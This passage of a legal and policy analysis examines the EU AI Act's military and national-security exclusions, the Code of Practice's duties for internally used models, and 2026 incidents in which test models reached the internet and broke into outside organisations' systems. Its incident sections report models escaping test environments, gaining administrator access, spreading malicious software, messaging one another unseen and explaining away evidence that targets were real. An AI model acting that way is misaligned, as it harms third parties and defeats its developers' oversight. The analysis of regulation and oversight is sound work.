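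Vogiatzoglou thinks this could narrow the AI Act's exclusion considerably. Article 2(3) treats private contractors like the state, whereas the Court distinguished between the two. In her view, the Court's case law is part of EU primary law and overrides the Act, so a future ruling could bring the exclusion into line with that case law. If only purely governmental activity stayed exempt, little of the exemption would remain, because security agencies often lack the money and skills to build AI without industry.

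The best reply comes from the same judgment. In 2006 the Court had held that EU data protection law did not cover the transfer of airline passengers' data to the American authorities, although the airlines were private companies. In 2020 the Court explained that the older directive had excluded state security in general, whoever handled the data, whereas the directive on telecoms privacy placed duties on the companies themselves. The wording of Article 2(3) resembles the older directive and is even more explicit. On this view, legislators can decide how far a law reaches, and in 2024 they chose to exclude military and national security uses. A court that wanted to overrule them would have to find that the treaties oblige the EU to regulate military contractors, a much bolder claim than any in the 2020 ruling.

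A more modest effect seems more likely. The Court has long interpreted security exceptions strictly, so it could leave the contractors' exemption in place but read "exclusively" literally and require governments to give reasons for calling something national security. A member state that labelled all border control as national security would then struggle to justify that label.

The rulings also affect AI through data protection law, whatever happens to Article 2(3). The GDPR has its own national security exclusion, which Vogiatzoglou interprets in light of the 2020 judgment. If an intelligence service feeds records from internet providers into an AI system, EU data protection law still applies, even if the AI Act doesn't. Only systems that use no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU, fall outside both laws, which probably covers much battlefield AI but little domestic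 surveillance.

### Systems that cross the line

Recital 24 deals with three kinds of crossing, and it does not treat them alike.

The first is a system with both military and civilian purposes from the start. The supplier must comply with the Act, while an army or secret service may use the product freely. The report from Mykolas Romeris University describes a Lithuanian start-up whose product detects when somebody photographs a confidential screen. One version is for banks and the other is for the defence ministry and NATO allies. The bank version needs a data protection assessment because it monitors employees, and it may count as high-risk under the Act. For the military version, the company can rely on Article 2(3) and NATO's principles. If the company also offered the bank version to the police as a dual-use product, the Act would apply in full.

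Vogiatzoglou expects the exclusion to push suppliers towards separate versions like these. But she doubts that this will always save money, since developing a product only for secret services may cost more than meeting the fairly basic requirements that suppliers would avoid. If she is right, many security agencies will use software that meets the Act's standards even though no law requires it to.

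Companies can also misjudge whether the exclusion covers them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, has a similar exemption for products that a manufacturer develops or modifies "exclusively" for national security or defence. In *IT-related legal challenges for defense companies with dual-use products*, the law firm Lutz Abel finds that many defence companies overestimate how much such exemptions protect them.

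Critics worry most about military systems that move into civilian use. Suppose an army lends the border police a drone that recognises faces. Under the recital, the Act applies even if the loan lasts only a weekend, and the police, as the user, must make sure that the system complies. The Commission adds that they must check this before they use it. This would be hard, because the army may have classified the training data, and the manufacturer never had to write the documents that the Act requires of civilian suppliers.

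This protection is even weaker for now, because the bans have applied since February 2025 but the rules for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027. Until then, a police force that borrows a military system has to follow the bans and little else in the Act.

Conversely, if an army uses a civilian system for military purposes, with or without changes, that use is exempt. The words "in so far" in the article limit the exemption to the military use, so the manufacturer keeps its duties towards everybody else. They rule out a literal reading of the recital's last sentence, which would release the whole system from the Act, including copies in civilian hands, as soon as one army adopted it.

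### Models in defence contracts

Article 2(3) exempts AI *systems* and does not mention models, while the two research exclusions in the same article cover "AI systems or AI models". Lawyers have paid little attention to this difference, but the drafting history suggests that it matters. In late 2021, before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models, the Council's draft of the scientific research exclusion also mentioned only systems. The legislators later added models to that exclusion but not to the military one. They may have forgotten, or assumed that an army always uses a model as part of a system.

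The question matters in practice because defence ministries now buy the same models as everyone else. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that also sells its models to businesses. The agreement is open to public bodies the ministry supervises, such as ONERA, an aerospace laboratory that also does civilian research. If such a laboratory used a Mistral model to improve an airliner's wing, the purpose would hardly be "exclusively" military, though the scientific research exclusion might apply if the system had been built only for research.

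Suppose Heron is on sale to companies across the EU and the Belgian defence ministry also buys access. The ministry's chat assistant is an exempt AI system. Heron itself is on the EU market because of its civilian customers, and Article 2(3) does not exempt its developer from the duties for models. Those duties probably extend to a version that the developer trains further on military data, since the Commission would treat it as the same model.

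Article 55 covers risks from a model's use, so the developer should in principle consider what the ministry does with Heron, but it may have no way of finding out. The ministry can keep its operations secret, and the EU treaties do not oblige a member state to disclose information if it thinks this would harm its essential security interests. If Heron caused a serious accident on a classified network, the developer might not hear about it, or might be unable to tell the AI Office without breaking national secrecy law. The developer's duties therefore still apply, but they are largely ineffective for military use.

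The civilian rules can also affect the ministry indirectly. Cheverton warns that rules for general-purpose AI may change what defence users can buy, even if their own uses are exempt. If the AI Office made the developer withdraw Heron from the market, the ministry could lose its supplier. The ministry would probably keep any copy on its own servers, since Article 2(3) protects member states' powers over national security "in any event". It therefore has a reason to ask the developer for the model's weights.

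The Act is harder to apply to a model that a company builds only for a defence ministry. In February 2025 Mistral and the German defence company Helsing announced that they would develop models combining vision, language and action for defence. Many such models will be too specialised to count as general-purpose, so the Act will impose no duties on them. But if a company trained a large general-purpose model on classified material and sold it to one ministry, the sale would, on the Act's literal wording, place the model on the EU market. The company would then have all the duties the Act sets for general-purpose models, including publishing a summary of the training content.

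The Act's drafters are very unlikely to have intended a company to publish a summary of an army's secret training data. A court could avoid this result in two ways. It could rely on the general reservation for national security at the start of Article 2(3). Or, if the company delivered a finished system, the court could hold that the model shares the system's exemption. The second approach would make the outcome depend on how the model was delivered, since a model supplied with a chat interface would be exempt while the same model supplied only as weights might not be.

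| What the ministry gets | Its AI system | The general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model that is on general sale in the EU | Exempt | Duties apply because of the civilian sales |
| A military version that the developer trained from that model | Exempt | Duties probably apply, as it is the same model |
| A finished system with a model built only for the ministry | Exempt | Probably exempt along with the system |
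| The bare weights of a model built only for the ministry | Exempt once the ministry has built one | Duties apply on the literal wording, but a court might well disagree |
| A model that the ministry trains for itself | Exempt | No duties, because nobody places it on the market |

Most of today's contracts fall in the first two rows, so the most capable models in military use are usually ones whose developers have duties under the Act. This offers only limited reassurance, because a defence ministry may want a version without the civilian safeguards, and the Act does not settle whether the developer may supply one.

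The American government's dispute with Anthropic shows what is at stake in such negotiations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. He also rejected the phrase "all lawful uses", because American law permits domestic surveillance. In August 2026 a judge struck down the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, finding it retaliatory, and another case is pending on appeal. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had already moved away from Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, concludes that a European developer in this position could rely only on its contract, because the AI Act gives it no regulator to turn to.

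That is true, but the exclusion is only part of the reason. Without Article 2(3), the Act would restrict some kinds of surveillance, but it would not forbid autonomous weapons or give a developer the right to refuse a government's terms. Anthropic had no AI regulator on its side either. It relied on its contract and then on the courts, as a European company could.

### Why such uses are hard to regulate

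If the member states agreed to regulate military AI properly, they would first have to find out which rules and systems already exist. Governments publish few of their rules on the subject. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security, and notes that outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. A regulator may also not know that an army has a particular targeting program, in which case it cannot check whether the army uses it exclusively for military purposes.

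An inspector would need security clearance, technical skill and independence from the ministry. The AI Act sets up no such body for the uses it exempts, though one is possible. The CTIVD, the Dutch oversight committee for the secret services, has reviewed the services' automated tools for searching public sources and published its findings. But it oversees only the Dutch services and has no authority over how neighbouring countries use the same software.

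The EU can also help to create military AI systems that it then has no power to inspect. It pays for military AI through the European Defence Fund, and Besliu describes two of the projects. In FaRADAI (€18 million), the German company Hensoldt develops AI that can adapt when data is scarce. EU-GUARDIAN (€13.5 million), led by the Spanish company Indra, automates the response to cyberattacks on military networks. Both companies also develop AI for civilian customers, though Hensoldt says that nobody has deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. Besliu found no EU institution with the authority to follow such systems once a project ends, and a Commission spokesman confirmed that the fund is for research and development and "does not go further than that". Gambula explains that the member states' sovereignty prevents the kind of central oversight that the Pentagon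 has over its own AI.

The hardest problem is that the law depends on what a system is used for, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the software. An inspector can recognise and count tanks, but the same language model can summarise insurance claims in the morning and intercepted messages in the afternoon, with no change to the file and perhaps none to the interface. Usage logs would show the difference, but a ministry that runs its own copy of the model also keeps the logs. The developer then knows no more than the regulator, and even if its contract bans surveillance, it may never learn whether the customer has broken the ban.

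## What the Code of Practice does about each gap

Article 55 of the AI Act gives little detail on how or when providers of the most capable models must carry out their duties, so the Code of Practice supplies it. Several of the Code's measures also cover a company's own use of a model, which the Act's article on scope does not mention. The Code therefore seems the most likely place in current EU rules to find duties for internal use. It contains much less on models withheld from Europe or supplied to armies.

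### A voluntary code that cannot widen the Act

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting, set out ten commitments for these providers in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, each with its own measures. The third draft, which the European Commission (2025) published that March, had 16 such commitments. Neither the third draft nor the final text contains numerical performance indicators, so signatories largely decide for themselves how often to test a model that their staff are using.

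Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company may withdraw its signature at any time. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. But following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company complies with the Act. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, will invite signatories to sign any new version.

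The Code cannot widen the Act. The Act's definitions override the Code's glossary, so "provider" and "placing on the market" keep their disputed meanings. In a statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the experts who led the drafting described their chapter as a way to comply with "one subset" of the duties for general-purpose models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls the Code "decisive" for whether signatories' internal models face oversight. This slightly overstates the Code's role, because it can settle what a provider has to do but not who is a provider.

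By signing the Code, a company can still promise more than the law requires. Measure 1.1 refers to all models that signatories are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". If a signatory broke this promise for a model outside the Act, the AI Office might trust it less in other matters, but could hardly fine it, because the Act's fines are for breaches of the Act itself.

### Who has signed

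By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, according to Kroet (2025). In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The reason for the drop is unclear. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that matters for the three gaps.

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", in a post quoted in *Tech companies decide whether to sign EU's AI code of practice*, an online forum thread. Meta later signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the list of signatories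 to the Code of Practice.

Companies that refuse to sign the Code still have the duties in Article 55 if they place a model with systemic risk on the European market, and they must show by other means that they comply. Refusing matters more for internal use, because the Act barely mentions it. Meta, which refused, can argue from the text of Article 55 alone, whereas Google signed and so accepted measures that explicitly mention use.

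### What the measures say about internal use

The Code's glossary defines the use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so it includes use by the developer's own staff. "Model" means all the versions that create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. Kwon and Casper point out that developers often internally use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A signatory has to include these versions in its assessment even if customers only get a version with safeguards.

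**Risk assessment.** Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess risks continuously throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission counts from the start of the large pre-training run. Most of this assessment consists of lighter tests, often automated, at "trigger points" that the signatory chooses and describes in its Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document on how it manages risk. The Code's examples of trigger points include the amount of training compute, the stage of development and who has access. Giving a model to the whole staff would be an obvious trigger point, but no measure requires signatories to include it.

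In a full assessment, signatories work out which systemic risks the model poses, analyse each one, decide whether it is acceptable and add safeguards if it isn't. At a minimum, they must do this before placing the model on the market. Worrying results from the lighter tests can bring the assessment forward.

**The decision to proceed.** Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue developing, marketing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Taken literally, this means the company behind Heron must make that determination in January, before its engineers start working with the checkpoint. But the determination is part of the full assessment, which may not be due until the launch in June. The company could say that it relied on its assessment of an earlier model, since the Code lets signatories reuse whatever is "still appropriate". That argument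 is reasonable for a small upgrade but unconvincing for a model with new capabilities.

For unacceptable risks, the measure lists keeping the model off the market, withdrawing it, adding safeguards and reassessing it. It does not list ending staff access to the model, although the general duty to make the risks acceptable before proceeding should include that.

**Automated AI research.** Appendix 1.3 lists the capability to automate AI research and development among 14 capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk. Signatories consider these sources when identifying risks, but do not have to set a separate limit for each one. Appendix 1.4 gives automated AI research more weight. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control may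 arise from models "autonomously creating or improving AI models". The idea also has a basis in the Act. As Pistillo notes, recital 110 mentions risks from models that train other models.

Appendix 3.2 also requires signatories to test the model with the software and tools it is expected to be used with. The European Commission lists this requirement among the provisions relevant to AI agents. If Heron will work as a research agent with access to the company's code and computing cluster, testing it in a plain chat window is not enough.

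**Security.** Commitment 6 fits internal models best, because it applies from the start of a model's lifecycle until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Signatories must keep a register of every place where they store unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, limit access to them and review that access at least every six months. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees, so signatories must run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to stop them from copying themselves out. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download, and signatories may phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable.

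**Serious incidents.** Commitment 9 also covers the whole lifecycle. If Heron copied its own weights to an outside server, the company would have to report this to the AI Office within five days of learning that the model was involved. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if somebody died. If the sandbox blocked the attempt, it would be a "near miss", which signatories must consider in their own assessments but do not have to report at once.

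**Responsibility.** The Code requires someone senior to be responsible for these risks. Measure 8.1 suggests that the executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research, manage the risks and that a different executive monitor them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this commitment by its purpose as well as its wording, and by the principle that EU rules should have practical effect. The same method would favour a broad reading of "use" elsewhere in the Code, but the report covers only this commitment.

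### When each duty falls due

The table assumes that the Act covers the model. "Launch" means placing it on the EU market.

| Duty | When it falls due | Depends on a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before launch. The AI Office receives it within five business days. | No |
| Lighter tests | At trigger points that the signatory chooses | No |
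| Decision to proceed | Before development, launch or use goes ahead | No |
| Security | Until the weights are public or deleted | No |
| Serious incident report | Two to 15 days after the signatory learns of its model's involvement | No |
| Full risk assessment | Before launch, and again after major changes | Yes, unless earlier tests call for one |
| Model Report | By launch, with later updates | Yes |

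The Model Report contains most of what an outsider would want to know. It describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models (Measure 7.1). It outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI, and how its future and more advanced models may differ from current ones (Measure 7.3). It also includes the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

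The AI Office receives all of this at launch. In Heron's case, it could learn in June that the model had been writing its successor's training code since January. It might have to wait until July, because a signatory acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. The interim version must justify the decision to proceed but does not have to include the account of the model's use or the plans for the next six months.

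After launch, the company must update the report if the model's use has changed materially. For example, an update would be due if Heron started out as a coding assistant and later ran whole experiments. Kwon and Casper object that providers decide which changes are "material". The company must normally send an updated report every six months for its most capable models on the market, but not for a more capable model that it keeps in-house.

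### A model that is never released

If the company keeps Heron for its own staff, the Code does not settle whether the company has any obligations. Under the narrow reading of the Act, Heron has no provider and the chapter does not apply. Under the broad reading, giving Heron to the Dublin staff as part of an AI system counts as placing it on the market. The Code uses that term in the Act's sense, so even the Model Report would be due by the day the staff get access. The Model Report does depend on market placement, but the two readings differ on whether that requires an outside customer.

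Anthropic's signature of the Code may still have some effect under the narrow reading. In April 2026, a Commission spokesman relied on the Code when he said that Anthropic had to assess the risks of a service it might never offer in Europe. Measure 4.2 supports his position because it mentions use separately from marketing, but Recital (b) supports the company because it describes the chapter as relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

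The AI Office may also learn about Heron from documents on the company's other models. If the company sells a smaller model in Europe, its report on that model must describe how the company trained it, which should reveal whether Heron generated the training data. The report must also describe how "more advanced models" may differ from the current ones. The company's Framework must include an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far, whether or not it plans to sell that model. The AI Office could work out from these documents that something like Heron exists or is coming, but it would not see Heron's test results.

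### A model withheld from Europe

If Heron is on sale in Texas but closed to Europeans, the Code adds little. No Model Report is due, because "market" means the Union market, and the argument about the Dublin staff does not apply if they have no access either. That leaves only the company's promise about models it is "using" and the hints in the documents on its European products.

If the company plans to release Heron in Europe in September, after an American release in March, it has to test and protect the model throughout. But the AI Office may not receive the Model Report until six months after the first customers receive the model. A customer could also bring Heron to Europe without telling the developer, and the report would then be due on a day the developer didn't know about. The 15-day grace period would not help, because the interim version of the report is due without delay.

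Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It had signed the Code and already sold other models in Europe, so its reports on those models should have described in general terms how its more advanced models might differ. It is not public whether the reports mentioned the new model's hacking ability. Even if they did, a general description would not have let the AI Office test the model, which British officials were able to do.

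### A model supplied to a defence ministry

The chapter has no measure on military customers. It covers only models, and the military exclusion exempts only systems, so the exclusion does not obviously remove anything from the chapter. If Heron is on general sale in Europe and the Belgian defence ministry buys a version without the usual safeguards, that version counts under the Code as a version of the same model. The Model Report must list the versions in use or on the market and explain how their safeguards differ. In principle, the AI Office should therefore learn that the ministry's version exists.

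In practice, the Code may not reveal a company's military work. Signatories must hand over Model Reports without redactions "unless they are required by national security laws" that apply to them. The exception also covers the laws of non-EU countries, so American secrecy rules could keep an American company's work for the Pentagon out of its report to the EU. The Framework must be unredacted, with no such exception, but it describes the company's procedures rather than its customers.

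The rule for incident reports is different. Signatories may redact them only as far as "other Union law" requires, and the rule does not mention national secrecy laws. A government would probably invoke the treaty exception for essential security interests instead. The developer would then have five days to report the incident while an official forbids it to disclose anything.

For security, the developer is also supposed to register every location of its unreleased weights, but a ministry that wants Heron's weights on a classified server may refuse to say where the server is.

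The four risks that the Code names also fit military use poorly. Three are mostly about attackers, manipulation or models that nobody can control, and the Code describes the fourth, cyber risk, in terms of "malicious actors". An army that lawfully uses Heron to plan an attack does not match any of these descriptions. Signatories must look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but no measure requires them to examine what an army does with the model. It is uncertain how the Act applies to a model built solely for one ministry, and the Code does not resolve this.

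### Does the Code leave the most important models unseen?

The Code's approach to internal use makes most sense for models that are later released to customers, as they often are. The leading signatories all sell models in Europe, and METR found in May 2026 that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones, which suggests that many reach the market fairly soon. The company must test and protect such a model while only its staff can use it, and must account for that period at launch. Skipping the early work would be risky because the Model Report must explain how the company decided to proceed.

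Kwon and Casper stress that until an internal system is placed on the market, the main document covering it is the high-level Framework. The detailed Model Report is required only at market placement. Internal systems also change all the time, with no release dates to prompt a new assessment. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) gives a recent reason for concern. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Under the narrow reading of the Act, such a model never needs a Model Report.

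Both views are partly right, because the Code covers much of how signatories should behave while a model is internal, but much less of what they must disclose during that time. The delay in disclosure is probably tolerable if the model goes on sale after two months, but hard to accept if the company uses it for a year to design its successors, or considers it too dangerous or too valuable to sell.

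Signatories must keep records of their key decisions and give them to the AI Office on request. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But it can ask about a particular model only if it knows or suspects that the model exists.

### What signatories have published

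Signatories give the AI Office their Frameworks and Model Reports but publish only summaries, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information. A company may therefore have told the office more about internal use than it has made public.

The companies' published frameworks were slow to reflect the Code. In November 2025, three months after the duties for models began to apply, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the Code with these frameworks. It used OpenAI's version from April and Anthropic's from May, both of which predated the final Code. xAI's version was from August and Google DeepMind's from September.

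OpenAI (2026) announced a public summary of its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The framework applies to models that the company has released to outsiders. It covers internal models only "in some cases", though OpenAI does not say which, and then only for the risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. This is considerably narrower than the Code, which has no such limit on internal use. An internal model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not obviously be covered by OpenAI's framework.

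Other parts of the summary are also looser than the Code:

- The Code requires continuous assessment along the whole lifecycle. OpenAI writes that its risk assessment "may take place" throughout it.
- OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests. Its examples of trigger points are the release of an updated model and signs that a model's risk has changed, not wider access for staff.
- A model with acceptable risks may receive approval for "continued development and internal use (where applicable)". This comes closest to Measure 4.2, but OpenAI does not say when internal use needs approval.

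The summary names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of the company's models in the EU and makes its board responsible for overseeing systemic risk there. That is sensible for products sold in Europe, but it is less clear what the Irish board can do about a research model that runs only in San Francisco. The summary may understate OpenAI's practice, since the company says its older Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond the law. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI's July statement on how it complies with the Act, describes testing models before release but does not mention internal use.

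Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. In its announcement, the company presented the framework mainly as a response to California's law, and it says the framework also serves "other regulatory requirements". The framework covers sabotage by AI and loss of control, both of which can happen inside a company. According to Anthropic's transparency page, however, its thresholds for automated AI research are in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on whether to continue developing and deploying its models. These reports come closer to regular disclosure about internal models than anything the Code requires companies to publish, but Anthropic could stop them without breaking the Code.

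Companies have published more about what their models could do for AI research than about what the models are doing. Pistillo lists several examples from 2025. Google DeepMind has one threshold for models that speed up AI research and another for models that could replace, at a similar cost, any of its teams working on better AI. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could not fully do the job of one of its junior remote researchers. Such results describe a released model's abilities on a given date, but not how many experiments staff hand over to it or to its unreleased successor.

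Some of the plainest statements about actual use came from interviews. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code and that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Measure 7.1 calls for this kind of information, but in a report to the AI Office.

The Code alone does not seem to have made reports on internal use standard practice. METR (2025) publishes an example framework that companies can adapt. The August version, based on the Code, had no section on these reports. METR added one in November, in a version that also drew on California's law.

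## Why internal use is hard to supervise: the 2026 test incidents and the EU's first enquiries

The dispute over internal use had no real case until July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing for hacking skills had got into the computers of outside organisations. Two of the models were unreleased. By early December the European Commission was considering formal proceedings against both companies, although lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the tests.

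### What happened and to whom

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the second week of July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running cybersecurity tests with weaker safeguards than its products have, in an environment that should have had no internet connection. The models got online and searched for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into a user's account on another, unnamed service. Inside OpenAI, the models gained administrator access to a research cluster.

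A research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1) and never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's products, played a smaller part, copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw that agents had reached the internet and were leaving messages for one another. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty let the test continue, Axios reports. In early July, the agents caused an outage. The security team repaired the server and the tests resumed, because the people in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a break-in. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

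The news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents. Anthropic's models had not needed to break out of anything because the company and its testing partner Irregular had mistakenly left an internet connection open. The models had been told in their instructions that there was none.

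- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into that company's systems.
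- An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Later accounts give different totals. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The four incidents involved four models but seven test runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case that the company does not count among the four. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, for which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Some press reports give a total of two incidents, one for each company.

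Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it mainly blamed the faulty test set-up and thought the models had arguably been reasonable to mistake the real internet for a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had explained away good evidence that their targets were real. The change could matter legally because a model's tendency to act recklessly, unlike a faulty set-up in one test, is the kind of risk that Article 55 requires its provider to assess.

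### Which of the models were on the market

The Act may treat these models differently, because a company's duties depend on whether it has placed a model on the EU market or intends to.

| Model | Its part in the incidents | Release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's IM1 | Led the break-in at Hugging Face | Internal only, never meant for release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Copied private test data from Hugging Face | Publicly available when OpenAI disclosed the incident |
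| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems in January | Anthropic released the finished model later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked one company in four runs | Released, probably after the tests |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Spread malicious software | In use outside Anthropic by June |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into one company | Unreleased when Anthropic disclosed the incident |

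The table shows general public release, but it is less clear when each model first reached customers in the EU. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) described GPT-5.6 Sol on 21 July as OpenAI's latest publicly available model. If Europeans could use it by then, OpenAI was already its provider under the Act and had all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

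Anthropic says its four incidents happened in tests of a kind it regularly runs before release. Under the Commission's view of the model lifecycle, the company would already have had to assess and reduce risks during the tests of the three models it later sold, if it was planning a European release at the time.

IM1 is much harder to bring under the Act, because OpenAI never meant to sell it. But it may share a pre-training run with GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale, and the training that began in May and June was reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. If both models came from the same large pre-training run, the Commission would probably regard them as one model, and OpenAI's intention to keep IM1 in-house would make no difference. If IM1 had its own pre-training run, it may have no provider under the Act. OpenAI's training records would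 show whether the two models share a run.

### How the Commission responded

The Commission said little at first. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, as calling Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in "silence". By 1 August the Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report in ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission gained the power to compel answers from the companies on 2 August.

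The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), but most of these requests probably had nothing to do with the incidents. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that copyright questions went to more than 30 companies and security questions to selected developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked those developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give to outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after its public release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that some developers received no request because her officials were already in close contact with them.

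On 9 October the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting. According to the European Commission, it covered incidents in which people lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI. The agenda therefore included both the summer's incidents and the form of internal use that worries safety researchers most. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

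Virkkunen spoke publicly about the requests in Dublin on 14 October, without naming any company. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, says both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, which the office considered insufficient.

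The October reports may describe new requests or the ones made in August. The three topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin (security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use) match those of the August requests. But Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, says the Commission sent its requests to the two companies in October and, citing Bloomberg, that it wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. That sounds like a second, more specific round.

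Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. That was still the case on 6 December. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law, and the Commission can close a case without a fine.

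### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and he finds it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. According to the Euronews article, other legal experts also dispute the Commission's power to investigate. Bot Mutiny quotes Scannell's remarks from that article.

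This reading fits the text well for IM1, because the pre-market exclusion covers "any" testing before release and IM1 had not been released. Scannell's argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. Euronews reported that the incidents took place before the models were on the EU market, but for Sol this can be true only if OpenAI had kept it out of Europe. If OpenAI had not, the exclusion no longer covered tests of Sol in July.

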